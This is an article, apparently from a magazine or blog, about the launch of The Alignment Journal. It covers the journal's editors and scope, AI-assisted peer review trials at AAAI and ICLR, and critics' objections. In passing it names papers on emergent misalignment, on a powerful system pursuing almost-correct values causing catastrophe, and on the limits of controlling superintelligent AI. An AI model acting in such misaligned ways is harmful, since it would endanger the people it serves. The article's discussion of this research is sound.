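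Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. Seven advisers, who do not normally handle papers, include Irving, Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. If famous names sway readers as much as they swayed the reviewers in Huber and colleagues' study, the board could give the journal some credibility before it has published much.

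The Alignment Journal's editors will judge papers on correctness, insight and value. According to the journal's statement of scope, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Serious caveats must be prominent, for example in the abstract. A paper need not be strictly new, but it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The organisers had applied a similar test to the ILIAD proceedings. For example, a paper comparing definitions of "agent" in academic work and on the Alignment Forum was welcomed in a comment under *Proceedings of ILIAD*.

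*The Alignment Journal* at first accepted papers by invitation, then opened to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its home page then listed four papers under review, which had three of the nine reviewers they needed. Visitors could nominate themselves for the empty places. One of the papers, "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment", gives a mathematical treatment of a worry that LessWrong writers had discussed since 2009, that a powerful system pursuing an almost correct version of human values could still cause a catastrophe.

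By early December the journal had been open for six weeks, too short to judge its effects. Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but did not expect to be that fast at first. Six of the nine places were empty when the journal opened, so finding reviewers may take longer than reading the papers.

### Faster reviews from AI

Large conferences have tested AI to speed up review. The Alignment Journal's survey of these trials describes one at AAAI, a major AI conference, which gave all 22,977 papers in its 2026 review process a clearly labelled AI review with no score. Each review took less than a day and cost under $1. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and finding technical errors was one of the AI's biggest advantages. But the AI was weak at judging whether a paper was new or important,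 and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

At ICLR in 2025, an AI system privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews before authors saw them. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, evaluators preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

The Alignment Journal will let authors and reviewers use AI freely. It may buy specialised AI reports for about $30 each and show them to reviewers only after they have written their own reviews, so that the reviewers don't all start from the same opinion. By default it will name the reviewers of accepted papers, which gives them a reason not to submit a chatbot's work as their own.

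### Which ideas the journal could help

The Alignment Journal would remove some obstacles facing forum writers. Its articles will have permanent identifiers, which make them easier to find and cite, and reviewers will write abstracts that explain a paper's assumptions to outsiders. Its effect on careers is harder to predict. Authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference, so a junior researcher who publishes there gives up a possible NeurIPS paper for one in a journal that a hiring committee may not know.

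The author also still has to write the paper. Each submission must already be a preprint on arXiv or one of four other servers, so a forum post isn't enough. The journal pays reviewers but not authors, and it doesn't reduce the work of turning a post into a paper, which can take a hundred hours in a case like Manheim's.

The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server refuses. This matters because arXiv requires computer science surveys and position papers to pass peer review first. "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", one of the four papers under review on the home page, surveys the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. If arXiv recognises the journal's decisions, such papers could go through review there first and appear on arXiv afterwards. The exception would not have helped Steven Byrnes, whose series arXiv's moderators may have rejected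 for its tone or layout.

The scope rules exclude much of the work that has reached outsiders. The table gives the likely response to some earlier ideas if submitted in their original form, with only the changes needed to make them preprints.

| Earlier work | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of Goodhart failure | Review | A conceptual framework that does not depend on a particular model |
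| Functional decision theory | Review | Decision theory is a listed topic, though reviewers would probably ask for the missing definition |
| Emergent misalignment | Uncertain | The editors want rigorous studies of misalignment in leading systems, but not tests of behaviour without a conceptual advance |
| Logit lens | Rejection without review | It reports what a tool shows inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings establish |
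| Barnett's keys-and-chests test | Probably rejection without review | A proposal with no results or theory |
| Responsible scaling policies | Probably no review | The journal is currently unlikely to review work on governance |

The journal therefore seems most useful for theoretical ideas that philosophers, mathematicians or economists could develop. It would have done little for responsible scaling policies or the logit lens, but both spread without a journal. The keys-and-chests proposal, which was tested only after twenty months, is a more worrying case, because neither machine-learning conferences nor the new journal have an obvious place for a short, promising suggestion. The journal accepts research agendas, but only if they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

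### Objections from commenters

One commenter on the journal's announcement thought most key questions about aligning advanced AI were philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take very speculative work. Riedel replied that the journal could only review a subject well if it had a good editor for it, and that at the start "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us." He agreed that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that mattered, and asked for examples of suitable papers. The commenter suggested Yudkowsky's report on timeless decision theory, the same report that Chalmers's correspondents had failed to understand.

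Academics may dismiss the journal if its editors accept speculative essays, but a journal limited to theorems and precise arguments would mostly publish work that academics could already have assessed.

The organisers wanted to attract outsiders, but another critic said the announcement assumed the worldview of the LessWrong community, so general academics might feel it was not addressed to them. Riedel answered that this was just how the organisers tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording.

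The organisers also turned down a suggested summary for journalists. Riedel said that the journal was mainly for other researchers and did not aim to increase popular coverage, which could be a corrupting influence. This is sensible for a scholarly journal, but officials will mostly have to hear about its papers from someone else. An organiser told another commenter that the journal did not yet plan to support replications, so a published experiment may still lack the independent check that Navaie looked for.

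### Reviewing posts where they already are

Informal posts may be able to get expert review without being turned into papers. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research publicly and leaves authors free to publish the work anywhere. Reinstein, who works with both The Unjournal and the Alignment Journal, has described The Unjournal's current push into AI economics and governance. The Alignment Journal mostly avoids governance. In April 2026, The Unjournal considered whether to evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord on how efficiently companies can improve AI through reinforcement learning (*Team Discussion*, 2026).

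Rogue Scholar archives science blogs and gives each post a permanent identifier, which makes posts easier to cite. Fenner (2026) announced in *Rogue Scholar is launching an Editorial Board* that editors would handle applications from new blogs and decide when to retract or stop archiving posts. The editors don't referee each post's argument, so the archive is much more useful for finding a stable reference than for judging whether a post is right.

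### How to tell whether a new venue works

The organisers of the Alignment Journal have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's feedback is positive. These measures would not show whether the journal's ideas are being taken up outside the field, because all of them could look excellent even if the same few hundred people wrote, reviewed and read every paper.

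The earliest evidence would be the share of reviewers who have never posted on the forums or worked for an alignment organisation, which the editors could report within a year. If that share stayed low despite fees of roughly $500 to $2,000 a review, lack of pay was probably not what kept outsiders away.

Citations from other fields would take longer to appear. Because nearly every submission starts as a preprint, researchers could compare outside citations before and after the journal's decision. Suppose accepted papers went from two outside citations a year to five, while papers that narrowly missed acceptance went from two to four. Publication would then explain about one extra citation a year. That estimate could be too high, since editors try to accept the better papers. The journal would also need several years of submissions to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

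A mention in the International AI Safety Report would be weak evidence, because its writers already cite preprints and know many alignment researchers. If a trade ministry or court with no such contacts cited one of the journal's papers, that would be stronger evidence, especially if officials had found the paper without a briefing from someone in the field.
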